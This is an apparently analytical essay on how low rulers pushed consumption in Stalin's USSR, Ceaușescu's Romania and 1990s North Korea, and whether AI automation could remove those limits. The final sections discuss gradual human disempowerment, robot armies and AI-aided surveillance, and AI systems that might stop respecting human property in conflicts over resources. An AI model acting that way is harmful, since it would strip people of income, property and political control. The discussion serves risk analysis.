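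Poland's government showed that it could cut real wages sharply if it used the army first. It imposed martial law in December 1981, arrested thousands of Solidarity's members and crushed the strikes that followed, killing nine miners at one pit. In 1982 consumer prices roughly doubled, and real wages fell by about a quarter.

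## How low could consumption be pushed, and what stopped rulers going further?

An army can break strikes, as Poland's did in 1981, but it can't do much about workers who come in late, work slowly or steal. Stalin worried about this as well as about revolt.

### The best wage for a ruler

Gregory and Harrison describe Stalin's choice with a simple model in which wages are the consumer goods workers receive. At the "fair" wage, people work as hard as they can, so higher pay brings no more effort. At a much lower "reservation" wage, they stop working. Between the two, effort rises with the wage. The ruler wants to maximize the surplus, which is output minus wages.

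In this made-up example, 100 is the fair wage:

| Wages | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 80 | 190 | 110 |
| 60 | 150 | 90 |

Cutting wages from 100 to 80 saves the ruler 20 and costs him 10 in lost output. Cutting them again to 60 saves another 20 but costs 40, because people now work much less. In symbols, if W is total wages, E(W) the effort they buy and Q(E) the output from that effort, the surplus is

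Q(E(W)) − W

The surplus, meaning output minus wages, is largest where cutting wages by one unit lowers output by one unit. A ruler who cares only about the surplus would not push consumption below this level, which can be far above the wage at which people starve or rebel.

Paying too little is a worse mistake than paying too much. If the best wage for a ruler to pay is 80, paying 100 loses him 10, because better-fed workers produce more and so offset part of the extra wages. Paying 60 loses him 20 and also brings him closer to a strike. A ruler who is unsure of the best wage should therefore pay slightly more than his best estimate.

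Nobody has measured this curve for the Soviet Union. Gregory and Harrison infer its shape from what Stalin seemed afraid of.

### What Stalin did when work slackened

When labour productivity fell, Stalin took it as a sign that workers "were not provisioned as well as last year", and he personally ordered consumer goods to the cities where productivity was falling. The Politburo spent much of its time on retail trade, deciding prices, the range of goods and even which new shops to open. This suggests that Soviet leaders did not think of consumption simply as whatever was left over after investment.

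The Politburo also cut the investment budget in 1933 and 1937, citing inflation and rising construction costs. Gregory and Harrison think the Politburo was protecting consumption, since heavy investment spending pushed up prices and reduced what wages could buy. They think it unlikely that a man as calculating as Stalin was acting on occasional impulses of kindness or financial caution.

The evidence for this reading of the investment cuts is indirect, because Stalin talked about "strengthening the ruble" and not about feeding workers. Both cuts also came during serious food shortages, so a government that wasn't thinking about workers' effort might have made them too. The deliveries to particular cities are better evidence, because they followed falls in productivity.

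Stalin also had to watch what workers considered fair, and the secret police collected private conversations and factory graffiti partly for this purpose. If newspapers reported repeated industrial triumphs, people might conclude that the state was cheating them and expect more. In 1935 a miner named Aleksei Stakhanov cut 102 tons of coal in under six hours, when the norm was 7 tons. The government publicised his feat and paid high rates to workers who followed his example. According to Gregory and Harrison, Stalin gave up the campaign because it raised other workers' idea of a fair wage and threatened inflation.

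### Who got the rations?

From the late 1920s until 1935 the government rationed food and gave more to workers in important industries. Stalin wrote the rules himself. One statement of the principle was "He who does not work on industrialization shall not eat".

The table above shows how much such a ranking can reduce total output. Suppose a ruler has 160 units of consumer goods for two equal groups of workers, one in steel and one in everything else. If each group gets 80, each produces 190. If the steelworkers get 100 and the others 60, steel output rises to 200 but other output falls to 150. The ruler gains 10 units of steel and loses 40 of other goods, which makes sense only if he values a unit of steel more than four times as much as a unit of other goods.

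Historians disagree about why Stalin rationed. Elena Osokina thinks he wanted to drive consumption down. Julie Hessler thinks he preferred ordinary shops and a comfortable life for workers, but that collectivisation, rearmament, war and famine repeatedly forced him to return to rationing. Gregory thinks he used rations to free resources for investment while keeping the workers he needed most working hard.

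Gregory's view is the best explanation for the unequal rations, and Hessler's for why the Politburo kept planning to abolish them. Rationing also worked badly. Gregory and Harrison report that illegal markets spread, petitions overwhelmed officials, and managers had to bargain or steal to get the goods they were supposed to hand out. Gregory thinks Stalin ended rationing because the goods were not reaching the priority workers.

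### Can fear replace pay?

A ruler can also try to get the same work for less pay by making people afraid. Suppose the threat of a labour camp makes workers in the example do the same work for 60 instead of 80. Output stays at 190 and the surplus rises from 110 to 130. But guards and police might cost 10, and workers might divert effort worth another 15 into protecting themselves. The surplus would then be 105, less than the 110 without the threat.

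Miller and Smith (2015), in *In the shadow of the Gulag*, argue that the camps mattered mainly for their effect on people outside them. Their formula for the lowest wage that stops a worker from shirking is

w = e + φ + re/q

In this formula, e is the burden of effort on the worker, φ is how good life is in the camp (food minus the hardship of the labour), r is the rate at which people discount the future, and 1/q is the expected number of years before a shirker is caught. A simplifying assumption is that nobody sent to a camp ever leaves.

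If e = 50, φ = 10 and r = 10 per cent, and the state catches a shirker after two years on average, the necessary wage is 50 + 10 + 10 = 70. Harsher camps that lower φ to −10 cut the wage to 50. If φ stays at 10 but the state takes ten years to catch a shirker, the wage rises to 110. Miller and Smith use this last effect to explain why Stalin attacked factory managers and specialists during the first five-year plan but restored their authority by 1932, since he needed somebody to notice who was working.

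A Soviet law of June 1940 made 20 minutes' unauthorised absence from work a crime, usually punished by up to six months' work at the same job with a quarter less pay. Between 1940 and 1952, courts handed down 15 million convictions for absence and for quitting without permission. For comparison, the public sector employed 31 million people in 1940.

But the threat of the camps makes people work harder only if those who do their jobs are safe, and often they were not. When a bus broke down, a whole group of normally punctual workers could become criminals for arriving late. Many real offenders escaped punishment because managers who needed labour covered up for them. In eight industrial ministries in 1947, almost a third of a million people deserted their jobs and courts convicted fewer than 55,000. In a column on VoxEU, Miller and Smith agree that random terror raised the wage the state had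 to pay and was economically counterproductive.

The camps were inefficient. They held about 2.5 million people at their peak, and in 1950 they needed one guard for every ten prisoners. Commandants cut the rations of prisoners who missed their quotas, which left those prisoners too weak to meet the quotas. By the late 1940s camp officials wanted to release most inmates. Stalin refused, but within three months of his death the police chief Lavrenty Beria released 1.5 million people under a plan that officials had prepared five years earlier.

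Gregory and Harrison conclude that coercion on this scale reduced the surplus. Their evidence is strong for the camps and the indiscriminate use of the labour laws, but weaker for the effect of fear on ordinary wages, because nobody knows what Stalin would have had to pay if workers had not been afraid. Consumption rose quickly after Stalin's successors relaxed the terror, as we would expect if fear had been holding wages down, but they also had other reasons to raise it.

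### Why the Soviet economy did not collapse in 1942

War can change how large a fall in consumption people will tolerate. In 1942 Soviet living standards were far below the level that had worried Stalin in the 1930s. Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, thinks the country probably could not produce enough that year to both replace its military losses and maintain its civilian population and capital. Civilians starved and froze while arms output climbed. Harrison asks why the Soviet economy did not disintegrate, as Russia's had under a smaller German attack in the First World War.

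He divides citizens into "mice", who obey orders and accept their rations, and "rats", who steal, desert or hoard. Neither group is morally better. Each person chooses whatever pays, and what pays depends on what everyone else is doing. These made-up figures follow the shape of his argument:

| Share of people who are rats | Payoff to a mouse | Payoff to a rat |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 120 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 |
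| 30% | 70 | 55 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 70 |

People gain less from staying loyal as others desert, because the country produces less and is more likely to lose the war. The first few thieves gain a lot from stealing, but the gains shrink as more people steal, because they compete for a smaller stock of goods and face more risk of punishment. Stealing becomes more rewarding again when defeat looks likely, because a thief may be able to keep a stolen cow or a piece of the collective farm under enemy occupation.

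With these payoffs, the country is stable when 10 per cent of people are rats. If a bad rumour raises the share to 40 per cent, people still gain more from loyalty and gradually return to it. Above 50 per cent, the threshold Harrison calls the point of collapse, people gain more from stealing, more of them switch to it, and the war effort fails.

If an invasion destroys so much that the payoff from loyalty falls by 20 at every level, being a rat is always the better choice, and the country collapses whatever people expected at first. If foreign aid restores 10 of the 20, the country can again settle, with about 23 per cent rats, but it collapses if the share passes about 37 per cent.

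Muscovites rioted and looted in October 1941, when they wrongly believed that Stalin had fled. Some Soviet collective farmers secretly agreed how to divide the fields once the Germans arrived. Food crime was also widespread. People forged ration cards, and officials sold food they were supposed to distribute. With so many people close to starving, the theft of a ration could be fatal to its owner, and the state often shot the thieves.

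Stalin tried to make desertion less attractive by having retreating soldiers shot and suppressing news of defeats. Hitler unintentionally helped him by offering Russian peasants almost nothing. Allied aid, worth about 5 per cent of Soviet GNP in 1942, gave people more reason to stay loyal. Although it went to the armed forces, it probably left more for households. Stalin told Khrushchev several times that the country would have lost the war without it.

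Harrison admits that nobody can measure how close the Soviet Union came to collapse. But under the model, people could endure in 1942 what might have caused strikes in 1932 because the war had made the alternative much worse. A ruler who cuts consumption just as far in peacetime, to build a canal or pay a bank, can't count on the same loyalty.

### Romania pays off its debt

Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ruled Romania from 1965, borrowed heavily from the West in the 1970s to build oil refineries, steelworks and chemical plants. Then oil prices and interest rates rose. By 1981 Romania owed about $10 billion, or roughly $450 per person, and could not keep up its payments. Poland was in similar trouble and kept putting off repayment, but Ceaușescu decided to repay the whole debt early. In April 1989 he announced that it was paid off.

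Spread over seven years, the principal comes to about 65 dollars per person a year before interest, which seems bearable even for a poor European country. Western buyers wanted few Romanian machines, however, so the government earned much of the money by exporting food, fuel and clothing that households would have used. It also cut imports and kept building canals and an enormous palace in Bucharest. In *Sovereign Debt, Austerity, and Regime Change*, Ban describes early repayment as a choice that led to a recession and a dramatic fall in consumption.

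From 1981 people in Romania could go to prison for storing more than a month's supply of basic foods. In most towns they needed ration cards for bread, sugar and cooking oil, and queued for hours for meat. Shoppers called pigs' trotters "patriots", because they were the only part of the pig that stayed in the country. In 1982 the government published a "scientific" diet and said that Romanians had been eating too much.

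Fuel was also scarce. Officials told people to keep rooms no warmer than 14 degrees in winter, and many flats were colder. The power went off for hours at a time, sometimes in hospitals, and state television cut its broadcasts to about two hours on weekdays.

These shortages harmed people's health, but the harm is hard to separate from the effects of other policies. Official infant mortality fell from about 29 per 1,000 births in 1980 to 23 in 1984, then rose to about 27 in 1989, when it was among the highest in Europe. Life expectancy barely changed during the decade. After the revolution, doctors found more than a thousand young children with AIDS, most of whom had caught HIV in hospitals and orphanages from reused needles or transfusions of unscreened blood. A lack of imported medical supplies contributed to these infections. Ceaușescu's 1966 ban on most abortions filled the orphanages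 and caused the deaths of thousands of women.

On 15 November 1987 workers at a truck factory in Brașov, in central Romania, walked out because the management had cut their pay after the factory missed its targets. Thousands of others joined their march to the city centre, where they stormed the local party headquarters and threw Ceaușescu's portraits out of the windows. The police arrested about 300 people. Courts convicted 61 of them, whom the government then moved to other towns.

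The revolt did not spread, and Ceaușescu kept consumption low even after he had repaid the debt and could no longer blame foreign banks. Georgescu (2023) argues in *The strange case of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu* that the repayment damaged the whole country.

The revolution began in the western city of Timișoara in December 1989, when people gathered to stop the eviction of a Hungarian pastor. The army fired on the crowds that followed, killing dozens, but withdrew after strikes spread through the city. On 21 December Ceaușescu promised higher wages and pensions at a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd jeered. The next morning his defence minister died, apparently by suicide, and the army stopped defending Ceaușescu. He fled by helicopter, but soldiers captured him and, on Christmas Day, shot him.

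In *The Fall of Romanian Communism*, Dragnea (2021) describes opponents losing their fear of the regime as the economic crisis worsened. But Romanians had already been cold and short of food for most of a decade. In 1989 they also saw communist governments fall in Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia without Soviet troops intervening. In *Political economy and the ghosts of the past*, Ban and Tamames (2015) argue that an economic shock creates chances for insiders, opposition leaders and mass movements, but doesn't determine whether a regime falls. This fits Romania, where years of low consumption created the anger and events abroad gave people reason to think protest might succeed.

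### North Korea's famine

North Korea cut consumption much further, and its rulers are still in power. Its factories and farms had depended on cheap Soviet oil and machinery. PISM's *Strategic Opportunism* reports that the Soviet Union accounted for 53.3 per cent of the country's foreign trade in 1990, and Russia for 2 per cent by 2000. Without fuel and fertiliser, harvests shrank. China reduced its grain sales in 1994, and floods ruined crops in 1995 and 1996. South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korean output fell by nearly a third between 1989 and 1998.

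Most townspeople lived on grain from the state's ration system. The government had been trimming rations since the late 1980s, and in 1991 it urged people to eat only two meals a day. By 1994 deliveries had largely stopped in the industrial north-east. In 1995 the government also cut the grain that farmers could keep from 167 to 107 kilograms per person a year, or less than 0.3 kilograms a day. Farmers responded as Soviet peasants had, by hiding grain and working on their own plots.

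Estimates of deaths range from about 240,000 to 3.5 million, out of a population of about 22 million. The highest figures are extrapolated from refugees' reports, and most of the refugees came from the worst-hit provinces. Many researchers put the toll between 600,000 and 1 million, while a later study based on the 1993 and 2008 censuses estimated roughly 240,000 to 420,000. The censuses cover the whole country, but they were run by the government that caused the famine.

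Kim Jong Il, who took over when his father died in 1994, adopted a "military-first" policy that gave the army priority over civilians. He kept more than a million people in uniform. When foreign donors sent food, the government bought less grain abroad with its own money, and some of the resources this freed probably went to the army. In 1999, when aid was feeding up to a third of the population, the government imported about 40 used fighter jets.

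This transfer of resources did not produce growth. North Koreans went without food, and many died, but the country gained few new factories. A Bank of Korea study, reported by Asia Business Daily, found that North Korea's capital stock grew rapidly from 1955 to 1989 and shrank sharply in the 1990s. By 2018 it was only 24 per cent larger than in 1989, which amounts to growth of less than 1 per cent a year.

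Households survived by trading. Workers stripped metal from idle factories and sold it in China, and women sold noodles, clothes and home-grown vegetables at street markets. The government tolerated these markets because it could no longer feed people, and later taxed them. In November 2009 it tried to win back control with a currency reform. It replaced 100 old won with one new won and limited how much cash a family could exchange. The reform wiped out many traders' savings, prices soared, and there were reports of protests. Within a few months the government had raised the limit and reopened the markets. This rare retreat followed an attack on people's means of feeding themselves, not the state's earlier failure to feed them.

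### North Korea's income from the war in Ukraine

North Korea's economy has recently grown again, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. The central bank's latest estimate is that it grew by 3.1 per cent in 2023, 3.7 per cent in 2024 and 3.5 per cent in 2025 (The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025*, 2026). Output in 2025 was about 26.6 billion dollars (Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*). Income per head was about one twenty-eighth of South Korea's (Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Economy Sees 3% Growth for Third Consecutive Year*).

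These figures are rough. Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* notes that the country has published no regular national accounts since the 1960s, and that some experts find the South Korean estimates too optimistic. The United Nations estimated North Korea's 2024 output at 17.2 billion dollars, while the Bank of Korea estimated it at 25.3 billion.

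Estimates of what North Korea has earned from Russia also differ:

- South Korean intelligence puts the gain from military aid at 13 billion dollars over three years, according to The Moscow Times (2026).
- A South Korean state-funded institute estimates between 7.67 and 14.4 billion from August 2023 to December 2025, as The Insider's *North Korea supplied Russia with military aid worth up to $14.6 billion* reports.
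- Bloomberg Economics estimates foreign earnings of up to 22 billion from 2022 to 2025, nearly four times the total for the previous four years (Aris 2026, *North Korea's sanctions-busting economy books a $22bn windfall*). More than 14 billion of this came from the war, according to Nasha Niva's *North Korea earned tens of billions of dollars from Russia's war*.

If the first figure is right, North Korea earned about 4.3 billion dollars a year, or 16 per cent of the central bank's figure for 2025 output. A central bank official quoted in NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth* said arms exports had stimulated the industries that supply them. But higher shell production helps households only if the government spends the proceeds on food or fuel, and NK Insider reports that Russia has paid mainly in military technology. Russia also sends food and energy, so households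 have probably gained something, though nobody outside the country can say how much.

### Five limits on a ruler

The consumption floor depends on what the ruler is afraid of losing. There are at least five separate limits, and Romania and North Korea reached different ones:

| Limit | What happens beyond it | Romania in the 1980s | North Korea in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical survival | People die or become too weak to work | Not reached for most people | Crossed for several years |
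| Work effort | Lost output outweighs the saving | Possibly reached | Crossed, as workers left factories to find food |
| Revolt | Crowds threaten the government | Brașov in 1987, then the whole country in 1989 | No large revolt known |
| Military loyalty | Soldiers refuse to defend the ruler | Lost in December 1989 | Kept |
| Elite support | Officials replace the ruler | Lost in December 1989 | Kept |

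The order in which a ruler meets these limits as consumption falls varies. Ceaușescu was overthrown even though nearly all Romanians had enough food to live, whereas Kim stayed in power while hundreds of thousands starved. Crossing the first two limits reduces what a ruler can extract, but he can survive it if soldiers and officials stay loyal.

The armies behaved very differently. Ceaușescu relied on his secret police and used conscripts as cheap labour on farms and building sites, so many officers had little reason to be loyal to him. Kim fed the army first, though ordinary soldiers went hungry too, and gave its generals more power. Officials' prospects also differed. In Romania a party insider, Ion Iliescu, took over as soon as Ceaușescu fled, and many of his colleagues kept their careers. North Korean officials had watched West Germany absorb East Germany and could expect South Korea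 to absorb their country too. In Harrison's terms, officials could gain more by deserting the ruler in Romania than in North Korea, where they could lose everything.

North Koreans were also in a worse position to revolt. Romanians worked in large factories that were still running, so they could stop work together and march. Many North Korean factories had already stopped, and their workers were scattered across the countryside looking for food. Romanians heard about the revolutions in neighboring countries on foreign radio, whereas the North Korean state could send people to a prison camp for listening to a foreign station, sometimes with their families.

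Foreign powers also affected whether rulers survived. The Soviet Union did not want to save Ceaușescu in 1989, but China kept sending food and fuel to North Korea because it did not want the country to collapse on its border. China still accounts for about 95 per cent of North Korea's legitimate trade, according to DW's *How China keeps North Korea's economy alive* (2026).

Two countries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. In Romania, the army's choice seems to have mattered most, because Ceaușescu had survived the Brașov protests but fell within hours of losing the army. In North Korea, the army never faced a crowd large enough to test its loyalty, so that loyalty may have mattered less than the hunger, fear and isolation that kept people from gathering.

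## Would the same limits hold if machines did the work?

Ceaușescu and Kim Jong Il pushed household consumption very low, but both still needed people to grow food, run power stations and carry rifles. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this kind of dependence. With the twentieth-century cases as evidence, the argument runs like this:

1. An economy can grow for decades while most of the extra output goes to machines, arms or exports.
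2. The rulers of such economies still had to feed the people who worked and fought for them.
3. AI and robots could take over the work and the fighting.
4. Rulers or owners could then push household consumption much lower, or simply neglect it.

History supports the claim that growth doesn't require a high consumption share. It also shows that rulers needed workers, although North Korea's rulers stayed in power after letting many of theirs starve. No past case can show whether machines will replace nearly all workers and soldiers. Even if they do, consumption might stay high, because the machines' owners might choose to share the output or be forced to.

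Kulveit and colleagues worry more about neglect than about a tyrant. In their account, firms and governments replace people because machines are cheaper or faster, and those that refuse lose out to competitors. They distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable or even get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, and eventually almost all activity serves AI operations such as building computing infrastructure. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures. The first resembles a fall in household consumption's share of the economy, and the second a fall in its level.

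### A wage of zero

If output no longer depends on human effort, a ruler's surplus is largest when wages are zero. In the earlier example, the ruler did best by paying 80 for an output of 190, which left him 110. If robots produce the same 190 without even the single worker in Tugan-Baranovsky's factory, he can pay nothing and keep all 190.

People may stay necessary for a long time if machines can do most jobs but not all. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy that combines physical capital with mental work by people or AI. As long as some essential tasks require a person, workers move into those tasks, and their scarcity keeps their pay high. Labour's share of income heads towards zero only when AI can do every essential task. The share that goes to AI software eventually shrinks too, because software is easy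 to copy. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of the chips, robots and other equipment that run it.

Rising wages would be a poor sign that people are safe. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

The need for a few workers also wouldn't protect everyone else. Suppose machines produce 1,000 units, but output falls to 500 if a small maintenance crew works less hard. The ruler has good reason to pay the crew 100, but their work gives him no reason to feed anybody else. Stalin followed the same reasoning in his rations for priority workers, though he needed far more people.

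### Revolt, soldiers and officials

A ruler who no longer depended on people's work effort would still have to worry about revolt, the army, other powerful people and the law. AI could weaken each of these limits.

Polish shipyard workers had power because the government wanted ships. People without jobs can't strike, though they can still block roads and storm buildings. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it spreads. The KGB also tried to prevent protests, but it needed officers and informers.

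Automated weapons could matter even more, since Ceaușescu fell within hours of losing the army. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government today can't do too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, and that any soldier can refuse an order. A robot would refuse to fire on a crowd only if somebody had designed it to. But a ruler with a robot army would depend heavily on the few people who could switch it off or turn it against him.

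Governments also need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or other income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. Such states can ignore their people, but oil has had very different effects in different countries. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it saved much of the income for its citizens. Kuwait's ruling family gives citizens jobs and subsidies. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president grew rich while most people stayed poor. Income that doesn't depend on citizens seems to strengthen whatever political system already exists.

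The rich and powerful might not resist either. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that elites have always depended on workers, and that capable AI and robots would end that dependence. Elites would then have no incentive to support a universal basic income and some incentive to dismantle public education. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic case. He also thinks that if people stop learning skills because machines outdo them, human productivity could collapse and GDP could shrink. That would resemble North Korea in the 1990s, when the economy shrank, more than the Soviet Union in the 1930s, when it grew.

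The elites Carvalho describes are more united than real ones tend to be. Supermarkets, carmakers and landlords would lose their customers if households had no money, so they would have reason to support a basic income even if they needed no workers.

### Would private owners keep investing?

Kalecki's objection to Tugan-Baranovsky applies to an AI economy too. Nobody orders private firms to invest, so they build a steel mill or a data centre only if they expect a profit.

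*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) describes how automation by private firms could cause a slump. Each firm saves money by replacing workers with AI, but those workers were other firms' customers. As sales fall, firms try to cut costs by automating further. Chen calls this a stress test, not a forecast, and assumes that AI eventually takes over only about half of all tasks.

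The model relies on workers spending more of their income than owners do. Suppose workers spend 80 per cent of their income and owners 20 per cent, and output is 100:

| Labour's share of income | Spent by workers | Spent by owners | Household consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| 30% | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

When labour's share of income halves from 60 to 30 per cent, output has to grow by about 47 per cent to keep consumption where it was. Other buyers also have to take everything households no longer buy.

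According to Xupeng Chen, new kinds of work may replace the lost jobs, labour's share of income may settle at a lower level, or it may spiral down to zero. Chen's proof in the main text doesn't establish when the spiral would begin. In its formula, faster displacement of workers makes the economy more stable, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The spiral is still a reasonable worry, but the model can't show how fast AI would have to improve to cause one.

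A 2025 essay, *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, concludes instead that AI-run companies could prosper by trading mainly with each other. It argues that investment booms in the United States, the Soviet Union and China ended because investment stopped earning returns. In its account, consumers mattered because people used new goods, such as cars, to become more productive. If AI did the inventing, chips and electricity for AI could drive growth as consumer goods did before.

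The essay is right that investment depends on returns, but it doesn't explain what the companies' owners would want all the output for. They might want more wealth, power over rivals, or projects of their own such as settling space. Spending the profits on holidays and yachts would count as household consumption, because owners are households too. In the past, states did more than anyone else to keep production going at consumers' expense, so a government buying weapons for an arms race seems the most likely customer for an economy of this kind.

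### American incomes and spending in 2026

*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* lists warning signs of an economy that no longer needs consumers. They include high unemployment and low inflation despite strong growth, a falling consumption share, and rising profits that come from sales between businesses and from smaller wage bills.

Profits in the United States are rising and workers' share of income is at a record low. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income from production. This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

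Most of the decline in labour's share came before AI could have caused it. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that, on another official measure, the share fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI.

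Xupeng Chen calls the gap between output growth and labour income growth "Ghost GDP". On Crosby's figures, this gap has averaged about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2000, so a positive gap is not new. The term is also misleading, because households receive dividends, pensions and other income besides pay.

Household spending has held up much better than labour's share. These are the first official estimates for the third quarter of 2026, from Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*:

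| United States, July–September 2026 | Growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| GDP | 3.4% |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% |
| Business investment | 12.7% |
| of which computers and related equipment | 37.4% |
| of which software | 9.6% |
| Housing investment | −3.3% |

On these figures, consumption grew slightly faster than output, so its share rose. The Bureau of Economic Analysis later raised its estimate of GDP growth to 4.3 per cent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If consumer spending grew by less than that, its share fell. Either change is tiny for an economy where households consumed 67.9 per cent of GDP in the 2010s.

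The first quarter looked more like the essay's warning. According to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate* (2026), investment contributed 1.35 percentage points to growth and household consumption only 0.37. But the two quarters point in different directions, so they don't establish a trend. Unemployment is also fairly low and inflation is persistent, the reverse of what the essay describes.

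Rainey writes that data centres squeezed out home building. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right if borrowing for data centres has pushed up interest rates, but the GDP figures can't show this. Part of the AI boom doesn't compete with American households for domestic output, because companies import many of the chips.

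Consumer spending can hold up while labour's share of income falls because much of it comes from people with high incomes. Xupeng Chen estimates that the top fifth of earners account for 47 to 65 per cent of American consumer spending, depending on the survey. Many of them own shares and gain when profits rise. But many also do office work that AI may soon take over, so their spending could fall quickly if they lost their jobs.

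### A small share of a much larger economy

If AI makes output grow enormously, households could receive a tiny share and still consume more than today. Suppose output grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000 while the household share falls from 65 per cent to 10. Household consumption rises from 65 to 100, or by about half. The outcome depends on how much output grows:

| | Output | Household share | Household consumption |
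|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 65% | 65 |
| Output grows tenfold | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Output grows fivefold | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Output grows by half | 150 | 32.5% | 49 |

The last row uses an example from Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), in which a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so that household consumes 25 per cent less. If households' final share of output is 10 per cent, output has to grow to at least 6.5 times its original level before households as a group gain anything.

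The total also doesn't show how consumption is divided. Suppose the machines' owners consumed 10 of the original 65 and consume 50 of the later 100. Everyone else's consumption then falls from 55 to 50, even though output has grown tenfold.

Growiec and colleagues consider a more extreme case in which AI systems control their own income and invest it. As long as these systems respect human property, a human economy and an AI economy can grow side by side. If the human economy starts at 95 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the AI economy starts at 5 and grows by 20 per cent, this is what happens:

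| | Human economy | AI economy | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| After 20 years | 141 | 192 | 42% |
| After 40 years | 210 | 7,349 | 3% |

The human economy more than doubles in 40 years but becomes a tiny share of the total. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or AI systems own the rest. A small country can live well beside a much larger one, but only if the larger one respects its borders. Growiec and colleagues think the human and AI economies could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, since they would share one planet. AI systems might then stop respecting human property.

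### When machines bid for the same resources

People could also become poorer without anyone seizing their property. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities expensive even as other goods became cheap.

Suppose a household's income rises from 100 to 150. It used to spend 40 on necessities (housing, food and heating) and 60 on everything else. If the price of necessities triples and all other prices halve, the same purchases cost 120 + 30 = 150, exactly its new income. If the price of necessities quadruples instead, they cost 190. Poorer households would suffer sooner. One that used to spend 70 of its 100 on necessities would need 225 after the tripling. Households that own land would gain, or at least lose less.

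AI data centres already compete with households for memory chips. Gangwar (2026) reports a forecast by the market researcher IDC in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. Supply agreements and orders for AI now take up about half of the available memory capacity.

| IDC figures and forecasts | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 953 million |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million |

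IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and a further 16.5 per cent in 2027. Its forecasts imply that buyers will spend about an eighth more on phones in 2027 than in 2025 but get a quarter fewer. Part of the rise in the average price comes from cheap phones disappearing from the market, so a given phone's price should rise by less. IDC also expects computer shipments to fall by 13.9 per cent in 2026 and 11.2 per cent in 2027.

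People who buy cheap phones lose the most. *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026) cites the research firm Omdia, which found that memory made up 59 per cent of the cost of parts in phones under $400. Omdia expected sales of more expensive phones to grow by 5.7 per cent in 2026. When steel ran short, Soviet planners cut the allocation for beds and saucepans. High memory prices similarly reduce the supply of memory for cheap phones, without an official having to decide that data centres matter more.

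This is a real example of AI companies outbidding households, on a small scale. People can keep an old phone for another year, but they can't postpone eating. Manufacturers can also build more chip factories, whereas nobody can make more land in the same way. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, although new capacity will probably go to AI first. Many of the data centres also serve people who use AI themselves, so part of this memory still serves consumers indirectly.

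### Votes, property and what owners want

Governments also support people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. Most pensioners do no paid work or military service, but rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them. Pensioners can vote, and younger workers expect to be old one day. If machines did all the work, people could still vote, but there would be no working majority to fund this spending.

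The money would have to come from the owners of machines. A tax large enough to matter would cause some waste, for example when owners hide income or move it abroad. Andrew Chen argues that explosive growth would make even very wasteful transfers worthwhile. Suppose half of every transfer is lost. If output stayed at 100 and the household share fell to 10 per cent, the state could tax away the other 90 and still bring household consumption up only to 55, below the original 65. If output had grown to 1,000, taxing 100 would raise household consumption from 100 to 150. (AI agents wrote most of the paper, and its human-written preface warns that a separate result, about when households would block AI, is wrong as stated.)

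Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on the use of AI software to raise less and less, because income shifts to the owners of chips and robots. They think the gains would be shared better through a basic income funded by taxing that equipment, or through "universal basic capital", which gives everyone company shares they can't sell. Current property holdings would protect people very unequally. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of listed shares more than 0.9.

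Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on the state for these payments, because the state could threaten to stop them and would no longer need its citizens to be productive for tax revenue. Soviet officials used this kind of power over villages when they cut off supplies of manufactured goods. Shares in people's own names would be somewhat safer than a monthly payment because the state would have to seize them openly, but they could still be taken, as Soviet peasants' animals were.

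McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, proposes giving a fully automated economy the goal of producing what people buy. He uses the work of Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician who won a Nobel prize for his methods of planning production. As in von Neumann's model, the economy consists of processes that use up some goods and make others, but here its goal is to maximise

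Σ pᵢxᵢ

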